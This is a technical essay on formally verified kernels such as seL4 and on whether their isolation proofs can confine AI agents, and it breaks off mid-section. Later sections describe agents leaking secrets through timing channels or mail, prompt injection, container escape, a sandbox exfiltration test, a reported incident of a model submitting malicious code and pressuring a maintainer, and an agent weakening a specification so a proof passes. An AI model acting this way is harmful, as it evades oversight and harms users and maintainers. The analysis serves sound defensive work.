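Atmosphere's noninterference proof covers one arrangement, in which two untrusted groups of programs, A and B, can each communicate with a shared service V but not with each other. Chen and colleagues proved that no kernel call by A can affect what B observes. They also proved that V works correctly and never passes memory from one side to the other. The seL4 theorem covers any system that meets its conditions, but it does not limit what a trusted intermediary like V passes on. The Atmosphere proof does limit this, but a different arrangement needs a new proof.

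### Amazon's hypervisor

Amazon has put a verified isolation layer into its commercial cloud. The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small Rust program that sits beneath the rest of Amazon's hypervisor. It controls the page tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine mediates all access to the virtual machines' memory, registers and devices, and that it is available on all servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor.

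In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced proofs of correctness, confidentiality and integrity in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant used for seL4. The models and proofs then totalled about 260,000 lines. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report that the total had reached about 330,000 by 2026.

Mulligan's announcement described the engine as correct "for all operations", but Chong and colleagues describe narrower coverage. The proofs include the main calls for managing virtual machines, power management and some of the code that handles memory faults. They do not yet include the virtual interrupt controller or the management of PCI devices, such as network cards. The engine's design puts it in the path of every access, but the proofs cover only some of those paths. Device management is a significant omission because of the danger from DMA.

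The team used two other tools, Iris and Verus, to verify the locks that coordinate the cores, so no single tool has checked the locks and the main proof together. Outsiders can also examine less than they can for seL4, whose code and proofs have been public since 2014, though Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs.

### Atoll, which builds on seL4

Neutrality, a Swiss company, is developing a hypervisor called Atoll for organisations that expect well-equipped attackers. It would run one copy of seL4 on each core. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2024 Abstracts* (2024), the company promised "fully-verified Integrity and Confidentiality" between customers' virtual machines. In early 2026 the seL4 Foundation said Atoll was still being built.

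The promise requires new proofs. Neutrality's *seL4 on Big Iron* (2025) argues for x86 servers because they dominate the market outside the largest cloud companies, but seL4 has no proof for x86 with virtual machines, and none for multiple cores on any processor. The slides also state that seL4 is "not the (only) root of trust". Atoll is meant to use network cards that each appear as many separate cards, one for each customer. If such a card mixed up two customers' data, no check in the kernel would detect it.

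Dividing the memory among the copies of seL4 raises another problem. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality proposes that a separate program divide up the machine before seL4 starts. This would clarify what state the kernel expects, but a mistake in that program could give two kernels the same memory.

Neutrality planned a working demonstrator for the end of 2025 and industrial pilots for 2026. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists the prototype at level 6 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness. Even if the company finishes its proofs, Atoll will extend the evidence from seL4 rather than add an independent result.

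### What the systems have in common

| System | What the proofs establish | What they are about | Cores | Effort in person-years | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Correctness, integrity, nonleakage | C code, and machine code for two processors | One | 11 for correctness | Cars, defence systems |
| INTEGRITY-178B | Restricted information flow | Hand-written model | One | – | Aircraft |
| CertiKOS, security version | Correctness, isolation of processes | C and assembly, through a verified compiler | One | – | Research |
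| CertiKOS, concurrent version | Correctness | C and assembly, through a verified compiler | Several | 3 | Research |
| Komodo | Correctness, noninterference | Assembly | One | – | Research |
| NiStar, built with Nickel | Correctness, noninterference | Interface and compiled intermediate code | One | – | Research |
| SeKVM | Correctness, noninterference | C and assembly of the core | Several | 2 | Research |
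| Atmosphere | Correctness, noninterference for one arrangement | Rust code | Several, with one lock | 1.5 | Research |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Correctness, confidentiality and integrity for the main operations | Rust code | Several, with locks proved separately | – | Amazon's cloud |
| Atoll | Integrity and confidentiality planned | seL4 with extensions | Several planned | – | Pilots planned for 2026 |

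A dash means no comparable figure is available. The effort figures are only a rough guide, because the teams proved different things and later teams had better tools.

Every system with a published line count has fewer than 10,000 lines of verified code. SeKVM and the Nitro Isolation Engine show that a product can be large if a small layer controls everything that matters. In both, the larger hypervisor can fail or be compromised without gaining direct access to a customer's memory.

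The designers also gave up features to make proofs easier. The security version of CertiKOS does not let processes send each other messages. Atmosphere has no way to take back a single resource, so a parent has to shut down a whole group of programs to recover what it lent. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier kernel, Hyperkernel, in which a program opening a file had to choose the file's number itself, because a kernel search for a free number would have been too hard for the automatic prover to verify.

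Atmosphere also accounts strictly for memory, for the same reasons that seL4's designers did without a heap. It gives each group of programs a fixed amount of memory and counts the kernel's own records against that amount.

All the proofs assume the hardware behaves as modelled. The teams must also trust their proof tools and, in most cases, the code that starts the machine. Li and colleagues exclude side channels, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that programs on different cores can signal through shared caches. Atmosphere's single lock adds another timing channel, because a long kernel call on one core delays calls from the others.

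The projects also share some people. Gu worked on both CertiKOS and SeKVM, and Bryan Parno on both Komodo and the Nitro Isolation Engine. Mulligan credits seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM as inspirations. But the teams wrote separate code and used several proof tools, so a mistake in one project would not undermine them all.

### Is seL4 still unrivalled?

Heiser called the breadth and depth of seL4's verification "still unrivalled" in the abstract of a 2026 article published by Trustworthy Systems. There is a good case for this, since the proofs run from security properties down to machine code, cover several types of processor, and now exceed a million lines. Heiser adds that seL4 has a sound analysis of the longest time the kernel can take to respond, the only one known for a kernel that protects programs from one another. No other system in the table has all these kinds of evidence.

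The other teams can reply that breadth should include multicore support, since most machines people use have several cores. CertiKOS has been ahead of seL4 there since 2016 and SeKVM since 2021, and SeKVM's proofs also cover protection against devices that access memory directly. Heiser's claim is fair if it is limited to seL4 running on a single core. In 2024 Lewis, who works on the seL4 proofs, called seL4 the world's most highly assured kernel and added the footnote "only when running on a single core".

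Heiser goes too far in another comparison, writing that all other verified kernels control access with lists of who may use each object. Atmosphere, published the year before, has a capability interface, although its capabilities are less flexible than seL4's. Heiser argues that kernels that use access lists are open to "confused deputy" attacks, in which a program tricks a more privileged service into misusing its own authority.

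## How much of the guarantee reaches a system built on the kernel?

Containment carries over to a whole system fairly well. If the policy gives one component no authority over another, the theorems show that the kernel protects the second from the first, however badly either is written. Correct behaviour carries over much less, because the kernel proofs do not show that a driver, a file system or an encryption program does its job, and the proofs that would connect such programs to the kernel are unfinished.

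### Which programs still have to work?

seL4 comes without a file system, network software or device drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". System builders have to supply these services as ordinary programs. Whether such a program belongs to the trusted computing base depends on the property one wants to guarantee.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, work through the example of a small drone. It was a test vehicle in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. One computer flies the drone, and another, the mission computer, handles the camera and the link to the ground. The mission computer runs seL4 with these components:

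- a radio driver and data link, which exchange encrypted messages with the ground station;
- a cryptography component, which decrypts and authenticates the messages;
- a driver for the internal network that leads to the flight computer;
- a Linux virtual machine, which runs the camera software and WiFi.

Only authenticated commands from the ground station should reach the flight computer. The cryptography component is the only one connected to the internal network driver, so no other component can send a command to the flight computer without going through it. This follows from the distribution of capabilities and the kernel's theorems, and establishing it doesn't require reading any Linux code.

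But the cryptography component could forward a forged command, and the kernel would deliver it because the component has a capability to send it. Klein and colleagues assumed in their example that the component checks commands properly, but this has to be shown separately. The internal network driver also needs checking, since it could create a command itself.

The radio driver needs less trust. Attackers who took it over could alter or drop messages, but could not forge one that passes authentication. The driver is therefore part of the trusted computing base only if commands must be guaranteed to arrive as well as to be genuine.

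### From a written description to a safe starting state

The security theorems apply only once the capabilities fit the policy, so some program has to set them up that way first. *Formally Verified System Initialisation* (Boyton, Andronick and colleagues, 2013) mentions a system with 3,500 kernel objects and 3,600 capabilities. It needed 2,500 lines of handwritten set-up code, and one wrong line could have given a program authority that the design denied it.

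Boyton and colleagues designed a general initialiser that builds a system from a description written in capDL, a language for listing kernel objects and the capabilities to them. In a small example, two threads called Alice and Bob share a notification. The capDL text lists the two threads, a CNode for each, and the notification. It puts a write capability to the notification in slot 0 of Alice's CNode and a read capability in slot 2 of Bob's, so Alice can signal Bob but Bob cannot signal back.

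The initialiser runs as the first program after start-up and takes six steps:

1. It creates all the objects from Untyped memory.
2. It duplicates its capabilities to the threads and CNodes.
3. It sets up the address spaces.
4. It sets up the threads.
5. It fills the CNodes with the capabilities in the description.
6. It starts the threads.

Let D be a wellformed description, and suppose the kernel has given the initialiser valid information about the machine. Boyton and colleagues proved in Isabelle that the following holds once the initialiser has finished:

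∃φ. φ is injective, and for every object x in D, φ(x) is set up as D describes

The function φ maps each name in the description to an actual kernel object. It is injective, meaning that two names never map to the same object, so Alice and Bob cannot share a CNode by accident. According to seL4's *capDL Loader* documentation page, the theorem also guarantees that the final state contains only the objects and capabilities in the description, apart from some leftover capabilities that stay inert after the initialiser has ended.

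This theorem applies to an algorithm whose formal description is about 400 lines long. The C program that implements the algorithm has no such proof and includes features the theorem does not cover. *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues, 2024) lists another initialiser, case-init, as formally verified. It is written in CakeML, a language with a verified compiler, but it supports only 32-bit processors and does not support the mixed-criticality kernel.

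Designers can use CAmkES to avoid writing thousands of capDL entries by hand. They describe components and the connections between them, and the tool generates the capDL. It also generates a proof that, with kernel objects grouped by component, the capDL gives the components the same authority over each other as the designer's description does. One can then analyse a few components and their connections instead of tens of thousands of kernel objects. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that the link between such an analysis and the theorems was still informal.

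### The gap between the specification and the manual

Proving something about a trusted component requires knowing exactly what each kernel call does for its caller. Sison pointed out in July 2026 that the seL4 proofs did not yet provide this. The C code matches the abstract specification, but nobody had proved that the specification gives callers the behaviour the reference manual describes in English.

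Facts about calls usually take the form of a Hoare triple:

{P} call {Q}

This means that if condition P holds before the call, condition Q holds when the call returns. For Recv, the call a program uses to receive a signal, P might be that a signal is ready, and Q might be that the program has the signal and nothing else it relies on has changed. Even this simple case required new lemmas, because the existing ones were not specific enough about the state that matters to the caller.

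The harder case is a blocking call, which makes the caller wait for another program. If no signal is ready, a single Recv involves several entries into the kernel:

1. The program calls Recv, and the kernel suspends it.
2. Other programs make calls and interrupts arrive, any finite number of times, without affecting the wait.
3. Another program sends a signal, and the kernel wakes the first program.

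Recv returns only then. The programmer wants one triple for the whole call, but existing lemmas describe one kernel entry at a time. Joining the entries requires a proof that no single event in the second step changes anything the waiting program relies on. By induction, the same then holds for any number of such events.

Sison found no earlier project that had attempted this for a call that waits for another program. The CertiKOS project had verified a call that waits for input or output. Boyton's team had needed about 10,500 lines to prove facts about the kernel calls that the initialiser makes, but the initialiser finishes before other threads start, so it has no other program to wait for. By July 2026, Sison's group had almost completed the proofs for some blocking and non-blocking cases.

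This gap affects proofs about trusted components. For example, a proof that the drone's cryptography component handles every command correctly would have to assume that the kernel delivers messages as the manual describes. The gap does not weaken the integrity or noninterference theorems.

### How far has the Microkit proof got?

The Microkit replaces raw kernel calls with four simpler concepts: protection domains (isolated programs), channels between them, calls from one domain to another, and regions of memory. It is meant for systems whose components and connections are fixed in advance. Its library, about 300 lines of C, runs a loop in each program that waits for an event and then calls the function the programmer wrote to handle it.

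Weibel and colleagues verified the library with Gordian, a tool that turns C code and its specification into formulas for an SMT solver. They proved, for example, that the loop never ends, that it receives exactly once on each pass, and that it never reports a notification on a channel where none arrived. The team fixed two errors while developing the specification and the tool, and the final verification found no new bugs.

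A complete argument needs several other links. The table combines their report with Trustworthy Systems' *Verifying seL4 Microkit-based systems*, a project page.

| What has to be shown | Position |
|---|---|
| The library's C code matches its specification | Proved by 2024 |
| The generated capDL matches the designer's description | Checked separately for each system, but not completely |
| The initialiser builds what the capDL describes | Proved for an initialiser that supports only 32-bit processors |
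| The simplified kernel model in the library proof matches seL4's abstract specification | In progress |
| Drivers and other components do their jobs | In progress |

The solver reasoned about a simplified model of the kernel, and the team still has to prove that seL4 behaves like that model. This missing proof is part of the gap that Sison described. In addition, the standard Microkit uses the mixed-criticality kernel, which Proofcraft has verified only for RISC-V.

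The incomplete check of the capDL is a more direct concern for mediation. It shows that the tool issued every capability the design requires, but not that it issued no others. The check had to omit capabilities to pages of memory because part of the kernel proof was not ready for 64-bit Arm. Weibel and colleagues call this "a minor and controllable limitation", and the later Arm proofs should make it easier to remove. Until somebody removes it, the check does not rule out extra capabilities, which matter more for security than missing ones. A missing capability makes a program fail, so somebody is likely to notice, but an extra one can open a forbidden path while the system appears to work normally.

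### When every part is correct

Weibel and colleagues ultimately want to prove facts about complete systems, such as that if program p notifies program q, q will eventually handle the notification. This can fail even when the library, the kernel and every other component meet their specifications. If another program, r, has a higher priority than p and keeps q busy with calls, q may never get to the notification. A builder can prevent this by limiting r's processor time, but a proof would have to cover scheduling behaviour that seL4's abstract specification did not define in 2024.

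Anjana Rajan, a former White House official for technology security, writes in a keynote abstract for the 2026 seL4 Summit that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". Rajan argues that verified kernels are only a beginning and that engineers need to verify how whole systems behave in normal, abnormal and hostile conditions.

The warning applies more to some properties than to others. The integrity theorem already covers every object in the system, so adding a badly behaved component does not invalidate it, provided the policy still fits. But a guarantee that something useful will happen depends on every component that could delay it.

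### Can somebody trick a trusted service?

Norm Hardy described the confused deputy problem in 1988. Suppose a compiler service has permission to write to a billing file, and customers name the file where it should put their results. If a customer names the billing file, an operating system that uses access lists confirms that the service may write to it and lets the results overwrite the bills. The operating system checked the write, but it used the service's authority when it should have used the customer's.

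In a capability system, the customer would give the service a capability to the output file instead of the file's name. A customer who has no capability to the billing file cannot pass one on. Heiser concludes that seL4 is not prone to confused deputy attacks.

seL4's proofs don't guarantee that a system built on it mediates every request correctly. A file server may hold authority over a whole disk while its clients request files by name. If the server opens a file without checking which client sent the request, it is a confused deputy, and every kernel check will still succeed. Badges can identify the client, but they help only if the server uses them.

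A service can also misuse its authority without being tricked. In LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group is building on the Microkit, small programs called virtualisers share a device among several clients and are responsible for keeping those clients separate. A faulty network virtualiser could send one client's packets to another using only the authority it needs for its normal work, and the kernel could not distinguish this mistake from correct operation.

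### What happened when people attacked real systems?

The best-documented trial used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, professional testers hired by DARPA broke into the original version, which Boeing had designed for safety rather than security. They could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they chose.

Boeing's engineers then did most of the work of rebuilding its mission software on seL4. Klein and colleagues describe a simplified version of the process:

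1. The engineers moved the existing software, including Linux, into a virtual machine on seL4. This alone did not make it more secure.
2. They put ground communication and camera navigation in separate virtual machines, with a small program to share the network.
3. They replaced the ground-communication machine with smaller programs in Ivory, a language that prevents many memory errors. The camera and WiFi software stayed in Linux.

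In February 2017, the helicopter flew a mission near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its systems. The attackers had all the code and documentation. The organisers had also given them root access to the camera's virtual machine, as if they had already broken into it. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety, and the pilot never touched the controls.

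This is good evidence that containment can work in a real vehicle. Starting the attackers inside one partition tested the boundary directly, and giving them the code meant the defence did not depend on secrecy. But the engineers had changed the architecture, the programming language and the kernel between the two trials, so the comparison cannot show how much the kernel's proofs contributed. An unverified microkernel in the same design might also have survived. The trial tested whether attackers could take control of the helicopter, so it is little evidence about leaks through timing. Even an attacker confined to the camera's virtual machine could send false data to the program that manages the mission, so that program has to check the data it receives.

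In 2021, DARPA invited people at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, to "steal this drone". Heiser reports that nobody compromised the seL4-based system. It is hard to give this result much weight without knowing how many people seriously tried, how long they had and what access they started with.

Anderson observed of the tiger teams in the 1970s that a failed attack does not show whether a system is secure. Attack trials are more useful for finding mistakes that a proof cannot reveal, such as a false assumption about a device or a badly designed interface. Klein and colleagues gave finding such mistakes as one of their reasons for letting the attackers see everything.

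### What would it cost to verify the rest?

If proof effort grows with the square of a specification's length, *n*, dividing the software into *k* equal modules reduces the effort from n² to:

k × (n/k)² = n²/k

Ten modules would then take a tenth of the effort. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly be longer in total than the original. If splitting the software doubled the total length, the effort would be 4n²/k, so ten modules would take 40% of the original effort and four would save nothing. Proving anything about how the modules work together would add to that effort.

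Verifying modules separately also requires that one module cannot corrupt another. seL4 isolates user-level components from each other, so a proof about one component doesn't have to cover the internals of the others.

LionsOS takes advantage of this. In an example system for a shop till, most components have fewer than 500 lines of code. The LionsOS driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, while the Linux driver has 4,775. If specifications grew in proportion to code, verifying the smaller driver would take about one seventieth of the effort. LionsOS can also reuse a Linux driver inside a virtual machine, though Heiser advises against this for safety-critical devices. He expects the verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027.

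Drivers remain difficult to verify because a proof needs an accurate description of the device. In the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit abstracts, Michal Podhradsky of Galois describes verifying an existing Ethernet driver in C. The team had to reconstruct the device's behaviour from its datasheet and replace the seL4 calls with stand-ins that had minimal specifications. The proof therefore relies on assumptions about the hardware and the kernel calls the driver makes. Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney warns that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, and describes deriving verified specifications from the hardware's design code instead.

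The main seL4 proofs need manual repair when the code changes, while a tool such as Gordian can recheck new code automatically. John Hatcliff's team at Kansas State University has a framework in which AI agents help write system models, component code and formal contracts for seL4 systems, and help verify the results. People still help design the system, choose and validate its properties, and audit the work. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, argues that AI is rapidly making formal methods easier to adopt.

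If Isabelle accepts a proof from an AI model, the proof needs no more trust than one from a person. AI models could reduce the work most in long, repetitive tasks, such as proving that each kernel operation preserves each invariant, or repairing proofs after a small change to the code. The effort might still grow with the square of the specification's size, but computing time would replace some of the person-years.

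People would still have to decide what to prove. An agent that writes both a specification and its proof can succeed by making the specification too weak. For the drone's cryptography component, the agent might specify that every message has the right format but omit sender authentication. Isabelle would accept a valid proof of that specification, but the component could still forward a forged command.

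## Do the theorems still hold when the confined program is an AI agent?

The seL4 theorems hold for an AI agent under the same conditions as for any other program. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that pursues a goal by using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. The theorems restrict how it can use memory, threads and messages on one machine. But most of what people want an agent to do, or fear it will do, happens outside that machine.

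### What carries over

The integrity and noninterference theorems hold no matter what calls a program makes, and Murray and colleagues assumed that all programs running after start-up are malicious and "acting in concert" to break the policy. The theorems therefore don't depend on how intelligent an agent is, what its developers trained it to do, or whether it is only pretending to cooperate. Agents in separate partitions cannot open a new storage channel by conspiring, because the theorems already cover programs that conspire.

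A noninterference proof makes no assumptions about how the confined program behaves, and few other safety arguments for AI have this property. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that tests cannot easily rule out that a system recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently. It also notes that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

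An agent's ability does matter for the assumptions behind the theorems. A very capable agent would put several of them under more strain:

- **Unproved code.** An agent that can read the public source code might find the next fault like the 2026 cache crash before the developers do.
- **Hardware.** An agent that writes and runs its own programs can try Rowhammer or look for undocumented processor behaviour.
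- **Timing.** Two agents can devise a code that works over a noisy channel. The leak that Ge and colleagues measured through shared kernel code was fast enough to send a 128-bit encryption key in a third of a second.
- **Outside connections.** Murray and colleagues assumed that partitions cannot communicate through external devices. Two agents that the kernel keeps completely apart can still exchange messages on a public web page if both have internet access.
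- **Physical security.** The 2013 proof assumes a physically secure machine, but an agent that can write to people might persuade one of them to plug something in.

### Memory pages and payments

The kernel checks operations on kernel objects, which do not include emails, payments or changes to a company's software. Suppose an agent writes a request for one of these into a shared page and signals the program that handles such requests. The memory management unit checks the write, and the kernel checks the capability to signal. Neither interprets the bytes in the request, so a payment to a thief goes through the same checks as a payment to a supplier.

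To prove that an agent cannot make an unauthorised payment, somebody has to define what counts as an authorised payment and verify the program that makes payments. The kernel can help by identifying which agent sent a request. If a builder gives each agent a badged capability to the payment program, the program can set a separate spending limit for each agent, but the program has to enforce those limits itself.

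*AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, takes a similar view. It cites seL4 as evidence that kernel isolation can be proved, and adds checks on an agent's intent, labels that track where information goes, and an analysis of what an agent could do by combining its capabilities.

### A secret, an agent and a mail service

Consider a machine with four partitions. Secret holds confidential files, Agent runs an AI agent, Mail Service sends emails, and Internet contains the network software. The policy allows these flows and no others between the four:

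Secret ⇝ Agent, Agent ⇝ Mail Service, Mail Service ⇝ Internet

When can the contents of Secret affect Internet? The function sources(n, s, Internet) gives the answer. We start with the set {Internet} and work backwards from the last turn:

1. Mail Service joins the set at its last turn, because it may inform Internet.
2. Agent joins only if it has a turn before that one, because the only other partition it may inform is Mail Service.
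3. Secret joins only if it has a turn before the last turn at which Agent could pass something on.

Secret is therefore in the set exactly when the run contains a turn by Secret, a later turn by Agent and a still later turn by Mail Service. Otherwise, whatever code Agent runs, nonleakage guarantees that nothing in Internet reveals what was in Secret's private memory, which Agent cannot read directly.

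The order of turns determines how soon a secret can get out. If the schedule repeats the order Internet, Mail Service, Agent, Secret, the data takes three cycles to get out. Secret passes the data to Agent at the end of the first cycle, Agent passes it to Mail Service in the second, and Mail Service passes it to Internet in the third.

Agent thus has no storage channel to Internet that bypasses Mail Service. It cannot write to the network software's memory or hide a message in the kernel's records. The policy also prevents every other partition from sending information to Secret, so Agent can never alter or delete the original files.

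Once the three turns have happened in order, the theorem no longer limits what Internet can learn about Secret. As with Filter in the earlier example, the theorem still holds even if Mail Service forwards every confidential file to a stranger.

Even a strict mail service can leak information. Suppose it accepts only 16 fixed messages and one approved address, and an attacker can read the mail at that address. The agent can convey up to log₂ 16 = 4 bits with each choice of message, so it can leak a 128-bit key in 32 messages. Limiting the number of messages would reduce the leak, but the mail service would have to enforce the limit.

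This policy would also frustrate most users. Mail Service is not allowed to send information to Agent, so Agent can neither confirm that a message was sent nor read a reply. Adding Internet ⇝ Mail Service and Mail Service ⇝ Agent would solve this, but it would also let strangers send Agent instructions hidden in an email, an attack called prompt injection. Agent would then have private data, content from strangers and a way to send information out.

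*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) argues that confining the agent in a single sandbox cannot break this combination, because a legitimate task often needs all three. It recommends dividing the task into stages, so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access and the stage with network access never receives that content. seL4 could enforce this division with strong evidence behind it, but the builder would have to decide where to divide the task.

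### Tools that arrive later

The noninterference theorem requires fixed partitions and permanent channels, but an agent may download a program or connect to a new service in the middle of a task. A builder who wants to allow this on seL4 has three choices, each with a drawback:

- Run the new tool in the agent's own partition. The policy stays the same, but the theorem does not protect the agent's data from the tool.
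- Create spare partitions at start-up. The policy must then already allow every flow that a future tool might need.
- Let a trusted manager create partitions as needed. As with the router manager, the noninterference theorem does not cover it, and somebody has to show that each new arrangement is safe.

The right permissions can also change within a task. In an example from Wang and Zheng, an agent needs network access to install some packages but should lose it before testing them. In their tool, Sandlock, the Linux kernel enforces the fixed rules, and a supervisor program tightens permissions in response to events such as the start of the tests. Sandlock is more flexible than a fixed flow policy, but its security depends on the Linux kernel having no flaw that the agent can exploit.

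Many of the tools agents use need Linux, which a builder can run inside a seL4 partition. An agent that took over this copy of Linux would gain no authority outside the partition, but it would control everything inside, including any passwords and other users' files stored there.

Reusing a partition causes a related problem. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a sandbox reused across users can carry contamination from one session to the next. The seL4 theorems treat two sessions in the same partition as one party. A builder would therefore need a trusted component to wipe the partition between users.

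### Accelerators

Large language models usually run on accelerators such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which typically fetch data and return results through direct memory access (DMA). Murray and colleagues called the absence of DMA the strongest restriction on the systems their theorem covers.

An agent that gained control of a GPU's driver might attack the kernel's memory in the same way as a malicious network driver. The hardware model also omits the GPU's own memory and caches, so the theorem does not rule out leaks between two agents that share a GPU. Servers that run large models have many processor cores, but the proofs cover only one.

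A builder can avoid the accelerator problem by running the model on another computer and using seL4 to confine only the program that carries out the model's tool calls. The theorems then apply to that program, provided the network card in its computer meets the DMA assumption. But the policy has to let information flow to the computer that runs the model, because the agent's prompts are sent there, and they may contain the contents of Secret.

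### Authority over remote services

An agent with a password or access key for a cloud service has authority that the kernel does not record. An seL4 capability sits in memory that no program can read, but an access key is ordinary data, so the agent can copy it into an email. The recipient can then use the service from another machine. Authority confinement does not prevent this, because no capability has moved.

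A separate partition could hold the key and make requests on the agent's behalf. The agent would then have no key to give away, but the partition would have to decide which requests to accept. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describes how Microsoft dealt with this problem in an agent that helps run cloud systems. Human review limited the agent's autonomy and permanent credentials increased the risk, so Microsoft compromised by moving control out of the model and into the software around it.

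The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in October that, during a hacking test there in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so a kernel that enforced their policy perfectly would still have allowed the attempt.

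### Could a proof cover what an agent does in the world?

Some researchers want to extend proofs from kernels to the effects of AI. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that this is the only guaranteed way to control a very powerful AI, since no amount of intelligence lets a system do what is provably impossible. In their plan, AI would discover useful algorithms and write them as programs that carry machine-checkable proofs of safety. GPUs would run only these programs, and DNA synthesizers would run only jobs that carry such a proof.

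They also argue that proof is necessary. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI might find that way. This is correct for a finite system with a complete description, because every state could in principle be checked. But a property can be true even though its shortest proof is too long for anyone to find. The argument also concerns the description of the computer, and Rowhammer shows that a real memory chip can behave differently from its description.

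Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader programme with three parts:

| Part | What it does | Counterpart in seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI affects its surroundings | Model of the processor, memory and kernel |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | Policy and the definitions of integrity and nonleakage |
| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification within the model | Isabelle |

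They require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate those effects. seL4's model has to describe only one computer, yet it omits timing, so it would not meet this requirement if the specification prohibited all leaks.

However, their programme also accepts an upper limit on the probability of harm in place of certainty. They give bridges as an example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade, without engineers proving that any bridge could never fall.

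Critics reply that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can describe the relevant parts of the world precisely enough for a proof to cover them. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of what it could do in a human body. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Self-driving cars are a simpler case, but no manufacturer has a proof that its cars cannot crash, even though it would benefit greatly from one. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

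Supporters can answer part of this objection with a cautious specification. For example, a DNA machine could accept only sequences from an approved list. The proof would then be about the machine's software and need no biology, but experts would still have to approve the list, and the machine would be less useful.

Supporters also expect AI to greatly reduce the effort of writing proofs, and there is recent evidence for this. Tegmark and Omohundro cited seL4 as an example of the "gargantuan effort" that proofs took when people wrote them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

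Making proofs easier to produce does not answer the critics' main objection, because a proof needs a precise description of its subject, which compiled code has and a human body lacks. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves wanted people to remain responsible for specifications. They also expected that the powerful verified systems people deployed would generally not be neural networks, but today's leading agents are built on them.

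One part of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal could work with neural networks. An AI system that nobody understands could be required to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, and a simple program would check the proof before allowing the action. They mention a checker for the MetaMath proof language that has only 300 lines of Python. The scheme works only if the AI cannot act without going through the checker. seL4 can enforce this on a single machine, just as it prevents Agent from reaching Internet without going through Mail Service. People would still have to define what counts as a safe action.

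### Policy or isolation?

Some engineers who build agents believe that isolation is no longer the main difficulty. Wang and Zheng write that Linux already has the necessary isolation mechanisms, and that the design problem is "deciding which policies should be enforced where". The AISI incident supports this view, because better isolation between programs would not have helped once the testers had granted internet access.

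A policy check can't be relied on if the agent can tamper with it. *AgentKernel* (2026) criticises a governance toolkit called AGT for running its policy engine inside the same process boundary as the agents it controls. An agent that corrupted that process might be able to change the engine's decisions, so this design does not meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof. Putting each agent in a container, a common way to separate programs on Linux, gives only limited protection. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* notes that containers share the host's kernel, and that one kernel flaw is enough for an agent to escape.

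Red Hat tested both kinds of protection in July 2026. It ran the same coding agent inside a virtual machine, inside NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox with a strict network policy, and inside both. It then tried two attacks:

- The first attack read the agent's environment variables, which can include access keys, and sent them to an attacker's server. The testers ran the command themselves, on the assumption that a prompt injection had already fooled the model.
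- The second used Copy Fail, a flaw in Linux kernels since 2017. It lets a program change the cached copy of a file that the program may only read. Containers can share these copies, so a change made in one can affect another.

| Protection | Sending data to the attacker | Exploiting the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine only | Succeeded | Failed |
| Network policy only | Failed | Succeeded |
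| Both | Failed | Failed |

Red Hat's test shows why neither defence can replace the other. The virtual machine had no rule about where the agent could send data. OpenShell had such a rule, but its enforcement software shared a kernel with the agent, so Red Hat warned that a similar exploit might corrupt that software. The test cannot show how often either defence would work in practice, because Red Hat sells the virtual-machine product and chose one attack to suit each defence.

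A system built on seL4 could provide the isolation layer, with much stronger evidence that isolation holds, and protect the policy engine from the agent. The policy engine would still have to make the right decisions. Engineers have started to apply formal methods to that problem too. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes using them to reason about permission changes for long-running agents.

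## What has been proved about checks on an agent's tool calls?

Researchers have proved that certain policies forbid certain tool calls. For a few systems, they have also proved that the code deciding on each call follows its policy. None of these proofs shows that everything an agent does passes through that code. The researchers assume it does, and they generally rely on an unverified operating system to ensure this.

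The tool call is a natural place for a reference monitor. A language model produces only text, and other software turns that text into a command, a payment or an email. A check at that point can block an action regardless of what caused the model to generate the call.

### Policy proofs and enforcement proofs

Write Π(s, a) for the decision of policy Π on action a when the system is in state s. A policy proof shows that the rules exclude every action of some harmful kind:

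∀s. ∀a. Harmful(a) → Π(s, a) = deny

An enforcement proof concerns the machine on which the agent runs:

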